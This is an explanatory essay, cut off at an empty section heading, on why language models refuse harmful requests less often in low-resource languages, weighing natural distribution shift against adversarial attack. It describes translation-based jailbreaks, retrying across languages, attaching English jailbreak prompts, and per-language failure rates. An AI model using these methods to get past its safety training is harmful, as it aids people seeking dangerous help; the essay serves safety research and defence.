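# Multilingual safety failures of AI models: natural distribution shift or adversarial attack?

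## What multilingual safety failures are, and the two ways to describe them

A multilingual safety failure occurs when a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gives a harmful answer in one language to a request that it refuses in another, usually English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2023) gives an early example. ChatGPT declined to help when asked in English or Chinese how to hide self-injury from other people, but tended to give unsafe answers when asked in Thai or Swahili.

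Researchers describe such failures in two ways. The first is natural distribution shift, where real use differs from the training data without anyone choosing inputs to cause failure. For example, a Swahili speaker in distress types a question in Swahili, and the model has learned from too few examples like it. The second is adversarial attack, where someone chooses an input to make the system fail. For example, an English speaker puts a request into Swahili because the English version did not work. The model may receive exactly the same words in both cases.

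### How models learn to refuse, mostly in English

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. These documents are in many languages, so the model learns many languages, but pretraining does not reliably teach it to refuse harmful requests. When Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety tuning, it answered about 57% of harmful English requests unsafely.

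Safety training teaches a model to refuse or safely redirect harmful requests. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes the steps that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic followed at the time. People judge the model's answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Next, annotators try to get past the refusals (red-teaming), and the developer patches the weaknesses they find with more training or with filters on inputs and outputs.

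The goal of this training has since changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model learns to reason over written policies, and the reward then penalises unsafe content according to its severity and credits any help given within those policies. Such a model often gives a partial answer or suggests a safer alternative where an older one would have simply refused. A good response to a harmful request therefore does not have to be a refusal, and current tests usually check whether the answer helped with the harm.

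Neither method gives the model an explicit rule that applies in every language. The model generalises from examples, and only testing can show whether it generalises to Zulu. Both 2023 papers use the term "mismatched generalisation", taken from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, for cases where the model's abilities extend to some domain but its safety training does not. The mismatch requires some ability in the language, because a model that knew no Zulu could not give a harmful answer in Zulu.

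Most of the safety examples are in English, partly because they are hard to make in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) lists the obstacles. Native speakers willing to write harmful prompts are expensive and slow to recruit, and human red-teaming rarely covers smaller languages at scale. Machine translation of an English prompt doesn't add the local extremist group or ethnic slur that would make it realistic. Other language models often refuse to write the data because it is harmful by design.

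The evidence is that safety training in English carries over unevenly to other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran controlled training experiments with a refusal dataset in 12 European languages. Training in English alone did not secure safe behaviour in the others, even for the same categories of harm. The gap looks wider for languages from outside Europe. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports measurements of models' internal activity on harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most pairings of language and model, less than 10% of the refusal signal found in English remained. Because the study did not count harmful answers, its results support the account of the mechanism better than they support any particular failure rate.

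### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much training text exists in them, not by how many people speak them. Deng and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining text for most models. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this measure, even though it has 285 million native speakers by their count.

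The other common scheme comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text they have, measured in Wikipedia pages, and how many labelled datasets, meaning text that people have annotated for some task. The richest class has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese, with 2.5 billion speakers. The poorest has 2,191 languages, 88% of those counted, with about a billion speakers and virtually no data of either kind.

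Researchers apply these labels inconsistently. Yong, Menghini and Bach place Bengali in the middle tier and Hindi and Arabic in the top one, while Deng and colleagues place Bengali in the bottom tier and Hindi and Arabic in the middle. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) criticizes PolyRefuse, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages, for using Polish and Thai as mid- or low-resource examples when only Yoruba is low-resource by standard criteria. A finding about "low-resource languages" can therefore depend a good deal on which languages the researchers chose.

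### Two papers from 2023

Deng and colleagues introduced the distinction between "unintentional" and "intentional" failures. In the first, a person who does not speak English asks something in their own language and gets past the model's safeguards without meaning to. In the second, a malicious user combines a foreign-language request with instructions designed to defeat those safeguards.

The team first ran a pilot study, using Google Translate to put 15 harmful prompts into 30 languages. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource languages. The main study used 315 harmful English prompts, made up of the 15 from the pilot, which came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and 300 from a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated them into three high-resource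 languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The team tested ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the answers in English translation, after its verdicts in the pilot had agreed closely with those of human raters.

For the unintentional scenario, Deng and colleagues sent the translated prompts as direct requests, with nothing added. For the intentional scenario, they attached a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to get past refusal. They took a popular one from a public website and left it in English. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe.

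| Request | Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Average of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | ChatGPT | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 | 10.19 |
| Direct | GPT-4 | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 | 5.96 |
| With jailbreak prompt | ChatGPT | 72.06 | 81.90 | 81.48 | 79.37 | 80.92 |
| With jailbreak prompt | GPT-4 | 28.25 | 40.21 | 37.14 | 44.76 | 40.71 |

In the table, the effect of language depends on whether the request includes the jailbreak prompt. With direct requests, GPT-4 was about six times as likely to give an unsafe answer in other languages as in English, and both models gave more unsafe answers in languages with less training text. Adding the jailbreak prompt raised every rate. GPT-4's average outside English was then only about 1.4 times its English rate, and a language's tier made little difference. Deng and colleagues suspect that the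 malicious instructions dominate the model's decision, so the language has little effect. When they translated the jailbreak prompt as well, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, perhaps because the model understood the instructions less well.

In a study published the same year, Yong, Menghini and Bach treated translation itself as the jailbreak. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back. Human annotators then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96% of the requests in English, 53.08% in Zulu, 43.08% in Scots Gaelic, 28.85% in Hmong and 15.96% in Guarani.

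The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that got through in at least one of those four languages. That is the success rate for someone who keeps trying languages until one works, and the rate for each language alone was much lower.

Many of the remaining answers were unclear rather than refusals. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused under 5% of requests and gave unclear answers to 66.53%. The unclear share was 65.77% in Guarani and 29.80% in Zulu. In these answers, the model repeated phrases, wrote nonsense, misread the instruction, or translated the request into English. Translation also produced less detailed harmful answers than an English jailbreak prompt did. Part of the protection in Hmong therefore came from the model's poor grasp of the language, and that protection will probably weaken as models improve.

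The authors told OpenAI about their result before publishing, as security researchers do with a software flaw. Their procedure was nearly the same as the one Deng and colleagues had used for the *unintentional* scenario: a harmful request in another language, with no jailbreak text. For Bengali, the two teams got similar figures from the same version of GPT-4, 12.7% and 13.27%. Deng and colleagues treated theirs as a measure of the danger to Bengali speakers, while the other team treated theirs as the success rate of an attack. Both teams took their prompts from red-teaming and benchmark collections, not from ordinary speakers, so the difference between "unintentional" and "attack" was who the researchers imagined typing them.

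### How far the problem has changed

GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT were superseded long ago, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the models people use today, but research habits have changed more slowly. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. English-only safety papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, as though the results held for all languages.

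The survey leaves out the main machine-learning conferences. It covers venues that were expected to be the most linguistically diverse, so a wider search might well find less diversity. The survey also covers developers' published reports on 24 leading models. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

Recent tests show that the safety gap between English and other languages varies widely from model to model. Government AI institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards outside English were slightly weaker, within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results, and that protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

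Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer open models on 200 harmful requests and on variants of them in up to 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, with 13.0% unsafe answers compared with 5.3% in translation. The translated variants also used new harmful details, so language may not explain all of any difference, but Olmo's increase from 0 to 13.7% is hard to attribute to wording alone.

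Frontier developers now test in several languages too, though not always in ways that would expose a gap between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results for single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 99.53% of the time with Claude.ai's. Both figures pool all seven languages, so a weak result in one might not show, and none of the seven is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure.

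### What turns on the description

When a model still answers a harmful request in one language but refuses it in another, its developer has to decide how serious the failure is. The robustness framing treats the failure as natural distribution shift and measures it by how often people who use that language run into it. The security framing treats it as a vulnerability and measures it by what a determined attacker can extract by choosing that language on purpose. Four practical choices depend on which framing the developer adopts.

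- The threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In the self-injury example the person at risk is the one asking, who has no wish to defeat anything. An English speaker with a translation tool and a plan to hurt somebody else is a different person to guard against.
- Sampling, meaning which languages and prompts go into a test. An evaluator can try to mirror what people really ask, or go looking for the combination that fails worst.
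- Tolerated error. GPT-4's 5.96% was an average over nine languages and 315 prompts. How bad that is depends on whether one expects many people to ask once each or one person to keep asking.
- Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A developer can make a model more cautious in the languages where it fails, and the people who then get turned away are mostly ordinary speakers of those languages. GPT-OSS-20B, which gave almost no unsafe answers in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, also refused 31.8% of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

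## Natural distribution shift: what it means for a language

Natural distribution shift affects many kinds of machine-learning systems, not only chatbots. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets in which it arises in practice. In one, researchers train a program to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals, then test it on slides from a different hospital.

Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals. Each domain d has its own fixed distribution of examples, P_d, and makes up a share q_d of the whole:

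P_train = Σ q_d(train) × P_d

P_test = Σ q_d(test) × P_d

A shift here is a change in each domain's share of the data between training and testing. For chatbot safety, the domains can be languages, the training data are the developer's safety examples, and the test data are real requests. English might make up 95% of the safety examples but only half of the requests.

### Covariate, subpopulation and concept shift

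In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same. For example, if every safety training example is in English, a Khmer request for help with stalking a former partner is a new kind of input, but the model should still refuse it, as it should in English. In most multilingual safety tests, researchers assume this kind of shift by translating an English prompt and keeping its label, "harmful".

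In subpopulation shift, the training data includes every group, but the proportions of the groups later change. Suppose 1% of a model's safety examples are in Hindi, and a launch in India raises Hindi to 20% of requests. Even if Hindi speakers ask exactly what they asked before, a weakness in Hindi now affects one request in five. If the safety examples contained no Hindi, Koh and colleagues would call the problem domain generalisation instead.

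They usually score a model by its error on the worst domain under subpopulation shift, and by its average error when the test domains are new. They also allow for hybrid cases, such as a domain that appears only rarely in training. Many low-resource languages probably fit that description, so this convention does not settle whether to report worst-domain or average error for them.

In concept shift, the right answer changes. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* notes that the requests a model should refuse vary with culture and law. A satirical poem about the king is ordinary in Sweden but can bring the user a prison sentence in Thailand, so a good answer in Thai might at least include a warning. Concept shift depends more on country and community than on language, since a Thai speaker in Stockholm may type the same words. Better transfer from English would not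 solve the problem, because the English answer is the wrong one to transfer. Detecting concept shift requires prompts written for the culture.

### Average risk and the worst-language rate

A developer who knows the unsafe-response rate in each language can combine the rates into one number in two obvious ways. Let r_l be the rate in language l, and q_l that language's share of use.

Average risk = Σ q_l × r_l

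Worst-language rate = max r_l

Strictly, q_l should be the language's share of *harmful* requests. Its share of use is a fair substitute if the proportion of requests that are harmful is about the same in every language. The figures below are invented.

| Language | Share of requests | Unsafe-response rate | Contribution to average risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 1% | 0.70 |
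| Spanish | 29.8% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Amharic | 0.2% | 50% | 0.10 |
| All | 100% | | 1.40 |

The model answers half of the harmful requests it receives in Amharic, yet its average risk is 1.4%. If the developer cut the Amharic rate from 50% to 2%, the average would fall only to 1.3%. Lowering the English rate from 1% to 0.86% would reduce the average just as much. Only the Amharic change would lower the worst-language rate, from 50% to 2%.

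The average is useful to a developer who wants to prevent as many harmful answers as possible. Out of ten million harmful requests, this model would answer about 140,000, and only 10,000 of those would be in Amharic, so that developer should pay close attention to English. But an Amharic speaker can learn almost nothing from the average about how safe the model is in their language.

Published averages often estimate the risk in a language picked at random from a study's list, rather than the risk to a user picked at random. For example, the 5.96% average that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 gives nine languages equal weight, so Javanese counts as much as Chinese.

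*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model to minimise average error. People who get poor results tend to stop using the model. Their group then supplies less data, so the next model works less well for them and more of them leave. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared from the data. Something similar could happen to speakers of a poorly served language, though it would depend on the general quality of the answers, because a person who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to leave.

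### Why the worst-language rate leans towards the security framing

A result from optimisation theory connects the two measures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to do as well as possible under the least favourable mixture of known groups, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. That sounds like a problem with endlessly many mixtures to check, but it reduces to one group:

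max over all mixtures q of (Σ q_g × r_g) = max r_g

The worst-language rate is the highest the average risk can be, whatever mix of languages people use. The average would reach that rate if every user wrote in the model's weakest language, which is Amharic in the example above.

An attacker who has found a model's weakest language can translate every request into it, which ordinary users of a global product don't do. *Minimax and Neyman-Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages* (Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues, 2021) describes minimising the maximum risk as a game in which scientists choose a model and "nature" then picks the language in which it does worst. The mathematics is the same if an attacker picks the language instead.

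Fairness is also a reason to care about the maximum, even without attackers. Hashimoto and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. On this view, the Amharic rate matters because Amharic speakers deserve the protection that English speakers get. The fairness argument doesn't cover a language like Latin, which has no community of native speakers, but the security argument does, because an attacker can translate into Latin as easily as into any other language.

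The worst-language rate also understates the risk from a persistent attacker, who can keep switching languages. A better measure of that risk is the any-language rate, the share of requests that succeed in at least one language, such as the 79% that Yong, Menghini and Bach reported. For the same requests and languages, the average risk is at most the worst-language rate, which is at most the any-language rate. Replacing the average with the worst-language rate therefore goes part of the way towards the security framing.

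Training a model to minimise its highest loss across groups can work well when there are training data for each group. Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces. Ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but only 41.1% in the worst group. Their method raised accuracy in the worst group to 86.7% and lowered the average only to 93.5%. It needed strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely, and without it accuracy in the worst group stayed at 41.1%.

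Results for languages are less encouraging. Ponti and colleagues tried the minimax approach on grammatical tagging and question answering in languages from under-represented families. They also tried a version that minimises average risk while capping the risk in each training language. Average performance improved modestly, and results for the worst language were mixed. These results suggest that a training objective can't make up for a language missing from the training data, though the tests did not measure safety.

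### Mismatched generalisation

The two measures describe the size of a gap but don't explain its cause. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced mismatched generalisation to the training data. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied dataset than safety training, so a model acquires many abilities that the safety examples don't cover. When a request uses one of those abilities, the model follows it because it hasn't been trained to refuse in such cases.

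Wei and colleagues list translation among many examples, though their own experiments mostly used disguised or reformatted English. They argue that making models larger will not by itself close the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode one form of encoded text, so harmful requests written in it failed. GPT-4 could decode it and gave harmful answers to about a third of them.

The same thing could happen with a language such as Hmong, where GPT-4's poor grasp of the language was part of the protection. As a remedy, Wei and colleagues propose "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For languages, that implies a model should reliably refuse harmful requests in any language it knows well enough to be useful in answering them.

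The paper is about attacks, but it attributes the failures to distribution shift. That explanation doesn't require an attacker, so it applies equally to a Hmong speaker who has never heard of a jailbreak.

The account leaves open what goes wrong inside the model. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) separates two possibilities: a model might not recognise a request as harmful because it had too little pretraining text in the language, or it might recognise the harm and still not refuse because it had too little safety training in that language. Using training data to distinguish them would require a breakdown of that data by language. The paper also reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4–99.5% of the time in all nine language arrangements tested. The comparisons used Spanish and Chinese, so they show little about languages with less text.

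### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for the answer inside the models. They tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages (ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource). The test prompts, 572 harmful and 500 harmless per language, came from an extended version of PolyRefuse and were machine-translated from English. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused.

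| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Lowest single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 4.4 (Amharic) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 54.9 (Burmese) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 (Amharic) |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | |

A language's resource level only partly explains how often models refuse harmful prompts. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of them and Qwen 22.9%. Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language.

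A non-refusal is also not necessarily a harmful answer, because the judge counted garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language replies as non-refusals. Qwen's 4.4% refusal rate in Amharic therefore does not mean that it gave harmful help 95.6% of the time. However, when people checked 600 of the judgements, most of the errors were answers that the judge had wrongly labelled as refusals.

To see whether the models recognised the harm, Aziz and colleagues examined their activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones in the high-resource languages, and took the difference. This gives a direction, v, pointing from harmless towards harmful. The harmfulness score of any prompt x is how far its activations h(x) lie along that direction:

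s(x) = h(x) · v

Removing the direction from the activations cut refusal in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in other languages. Its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guesswork), was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model seldom refused.

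The level of the scores changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model usually refuses when a prompt scores above 10. Harmless English prompts score about 2 and harmful ones about 12, compared with 0 and 7 in Khmer. The harmful Khmer prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, but not high enough to usually lead to refusal. The researchers tested this by adding the harmfulness direction to the activations. Refusal in low-resource languages recovered, but this required adding more of the direction than in high-resource languages.

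### Repair by recalibration

If the scores are merely too low, developers should be able to move the threshold without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier from the high-resource data and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the activations, which pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise, it removes the direction.

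They compared this with two earlier methods of steering activations, CAST and AdaSteer, adapted to use the same data. The table shows averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. The last column is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. This is their main measure because a model that refuses everything would score zero.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Difference |
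|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |
| Recalibration by Aziz and colleagues | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |

CAST did no better on this measure than leaving the models unchanged, and AdaSteer did much worse because it refused over half of the harmless prompts. Recalibration had the best difference in 17 of the 18 pairings of model and language. The target-language examples helped Llama most. Recalibration with high-resource data alone lowered Llama's difference from 26.6 to 19.0, but adding the 64 target-language examples raised it to 41.5.

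Even so, the repaired models failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts. In Gemma, nearly all of these failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, about two-thirds were prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged, but the model didn't refuse them even after the system added the direction. For Qwen in Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts but the model refused only 32.2%, a gap that a threshold set too high can't explain.

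The team also tested culture-specific harms with IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian and related languages. Its prompts cover topics such as regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology. On 1,316 prompts about regional sensitivities, the classifier missed only 2.4–3.3%. Yet Qwen failed to refuse 39.4% of the prompts despite a correct label, and Llama failed to refuse 49.8%. The classifier still recognized harm surprisingly well under what looks like concept shift, although the harmless prompts in this comparison were general instructions with no sensitive local content.

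The method needs access to a model's activations, so only the developer, or someone running an open model, can apply it. Whether it would work against someone trying to evade it is a separate question.

### Whether the harmfulness signal survives

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, the study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, seems to contradict this diagnosis. Its authors also took the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, once in English (r_en) and once in each African language (r_l). They then calculated how much of the English difference reappeared:

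Retained component = (r_en · r_l) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

At the reported layer, the result was below 10% for 11 of the 12 pairings of language and model. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%. Several values were negative, including −7.4% for Amharic in Llama.

The two studies measure different things: the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the retained component depends on the distance between the averages. If harmful and harmless prompts average 10 and 0 in English, but 1 and 0 in Twi, the retained component is 10%. A classifier can still separate the two groups almost perfectly if the Twi scores are tightly bunched around their averages. The signal can therefore be weak but still readable, and a weak signal is roughly what Aziz and colleagues found when they saw the scores shift downward.

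That does not explain the negative values, which mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. Both teams tested the same versions of Qwen and Llama in Amharic and Swahili. Three of those four model-language pairs have a negative retained component, but Aziz and colleagues report separation far above chance in every low-resource language.

The choice of harmless prompts may account for much of the conflict. Aziz and colleagues translated one set of harmless instructions into all their languages. The African study took its harmless prompts from a different dataset in English than in the other languages, and its Twi prompts from a collection of parallel translations. The differences it measured between harmful and harmless prompts therefore also reflect topic, style and length, so the design of Aziz and colleagues is cleaner in this respect.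 The teams also examined different layers, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction, while the African study used only English.

Their design has its own weakness, though, which Balani and Panda (2026) point out in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. Its harmless prompts look nothing like the harmful ones, so a classifier could separate the two by surface features without detecting harm. Balani and Panda trained a classifier on Qwen's activations for English prompts and tested it in nine other languages, first with obviously harmless prompts and then with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, along the lines of "How do I kill a process on my computer?"

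With the easy prompts, the AUC was at least 0.977 in every language. With the look-alikes, it stayed at 0.96 or higher in French, Spanish and Mandarin but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and to 0.56 in Amharic, barely better than guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse, showed a similar pattern.

Poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, and the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions scored about equally well for similarity to the originals. Yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. A general similarity score could still miss a single wrong word that turns a look-alike into nonsense. The number of fragments into which a model splits each word explained about half of the effect of resource level, but nine languages are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

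Evidence from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik suggests that refusal weakens to different degrees in different languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, a larger Qwen model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the failure rate to about 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian, so the number of speakers is a poor guide to how reliably a model refuses harmful prompts in a language.

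These results support a narrower claim than the title of the paper by Aziz and colleagues. Models retain some information about harm in low-resource languages but often fail to act on it. That information seems coarser than in English, good enough to tell a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe but much less reliable for telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. The repaired models refused 12.7% of harmless prompts, and the rate may therefore be higher for harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

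### Whether a foreseeable gap is natural

Developers have known about this problem since at least 2023, and they decide which languages their safety training covers. According to the African study, models of the size it tested are by design not explicitly safety-aligned on African languages. One might object that a gap the developer could foresee and chose to leave is not "natural".

The objection confuses the developer's choices with the users'. Here, a shift is natural if nobody picks the *inputs* in order to cause failure. In the notation of Koh and colleagues, the developer always chooses the training shares, and the users determine the test shares. A hospital that buys a tumour detector trained elsewhere can foresee that its own slides will look different, but the shift is still natural because neither patients nor doctors are trying to fool the program. Foresight does matter when judging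 whether the developer is to blame.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Under their definition, a set of unmodified photographs is natural even if it was selected because an earlier model had misclassified them. By analogy, a Swahili speaker's own question would be natural even if a tester chose it because it caused a failure, while a machine-translated English prompt would be synthetic.

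That analogy raises a doubt about most of the evidence above, which comes from translated prompts. Across 204 image models, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Training on more diverse data was the only intervention that helped with several natural shifts. Language models may behave differently, but refusal rates on translated prompts could be a poor predictor of how models respond to prompts that Khmer speakers write themselves.

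The objection is right that "natural" can make a decision sound like an accident. Koh and colleagues say that collecting training data from every domain is often infeasible, which is true of the world's languages as a whole. At 64 examples each, the 2,191 languages in Joshi and colleagues' lowest-resource class would need about 140,000 prompts, many of them in languages with few available translators. But the six low-resource languages in the study by Aziz and colleagues needed only 384 prompts in total. A developer that advertises its product in Swahili can hardly call that infeasible, even if native-written prompts would cost much more than machine translations.

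If a developer can predict from public research which languages its safety training has missed, anyone else who reads that research can too.

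## Adversarial attack: what it means for a language

Translating a harmful request into Zulu because a model refuses less often in that language is an adversarial attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018). In their view, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and it needs no special properties of its own.

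Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it with ordinary pictures of things like a traffic cone. Gilmer and colleagues, who cite this example, call the simplest form of such an attack the "test set attack". The attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged and waits for a mistake, which works against any system that makes mistakes in normal use. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of direct requests in Bengali, so an attacker who copied similar requests from Bengali speakers would have succeeded about one time in eight.

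In 2018, most research on adversarial examples considered only tiny changes to an image that a person would hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system where an attacker would need to be that subtle. They asked researchers to specify the attacker's goal and knowledge, which inputs the attacker may use, and whether the attacker acts before or after the defender.

### An attacker with a translation tool

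An attacker may want a particular error or any error. Someone who wants a screenshot to embarrass a developer needs only one harmful answer, on any subject and in any language, while someone planning a particular crime needs an accurate answer to a specific request. The any-language rate is closer to the second attacker's chance of success than to the first's.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker has an easier method. Researchers have designed stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but a vandal could simply knock the sign over. In 2023, attackers had a similar alternative to translation. Yong and colleagues found that a popular English jailbreak prompt got GPT-4 to engage with 55.77% of harmful requests, slightly more than translation into Zulu did. Attackers could still have used the English prompt even if better safety training had stopped the attacks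 in Zulu.

Translation can work as a "black-box" attack, meaning one in which the attacker sees only the system's outputs. The attacker doesn't have to speak the language or know how the developer trained the model. Knowing in which languages a model is easier to misuse saves some attempts, but those languages may differ from one model to the next. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on harmful tasks in seven languages. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in Urdu, Ukrainian and French than in English. Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Telugu and Hindi, mainly because it used its tools less well in those languages, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences.

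Translation changes every word of a request but has to keep its meaning. Gilmer and colleagues compare several kinds of constraint on an attacker's inputs, and the closest to this one is their example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match. The streamer can crop or re-film the picture as crudely as necessary to evade an automatic copyright filter, as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. Similarly, a request in Zulu can look nothing like the English original, as long as the model still understands it. GPT-4 misunderstood some translated requests for a computer script as being about a script for a play.

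The attacker usually has the advantage of acting after the developer has released a model, and can try languages until one works. However, Gilmer and colleagues point out that if an attack procedure doesn't depend on the model, its inputs follow a predictable distribution, so the developer can collect them and train on them. Running a standard list of requests through Google Translate is such a procedure, and a developer can do it before release.

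Deng and colleagues tried a defence of this kind. They had ChatGPT generate examples of safe behaviour and translate them, producing 500 training examples across English and their nine other languages. After fine-tuning on these, ChatGPT's average unsafe-response rate on direct requests fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. But the training covered every language in the test, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker used a language outside that set.

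In their tests, SeaLLM-v2, an open model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, answered only 2.86% of requests unsafely in Vietnamese, 4.44% in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese, but 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili. An attacker would avoid the languages that the developer had covered. However, well over half of the model's replies in Bengali and Swahili were garbled or irrelevant, so using them would also have wasted a lot of the attacker's time.

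An attacker can also try more than once. Google lists disabling malicious accounts among its defences for Gemini, so someone who sends the same dangerous request in nine languages could lose the account before finding a language that works. Nobody can impose that limit on an open model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

### Minimax robustness

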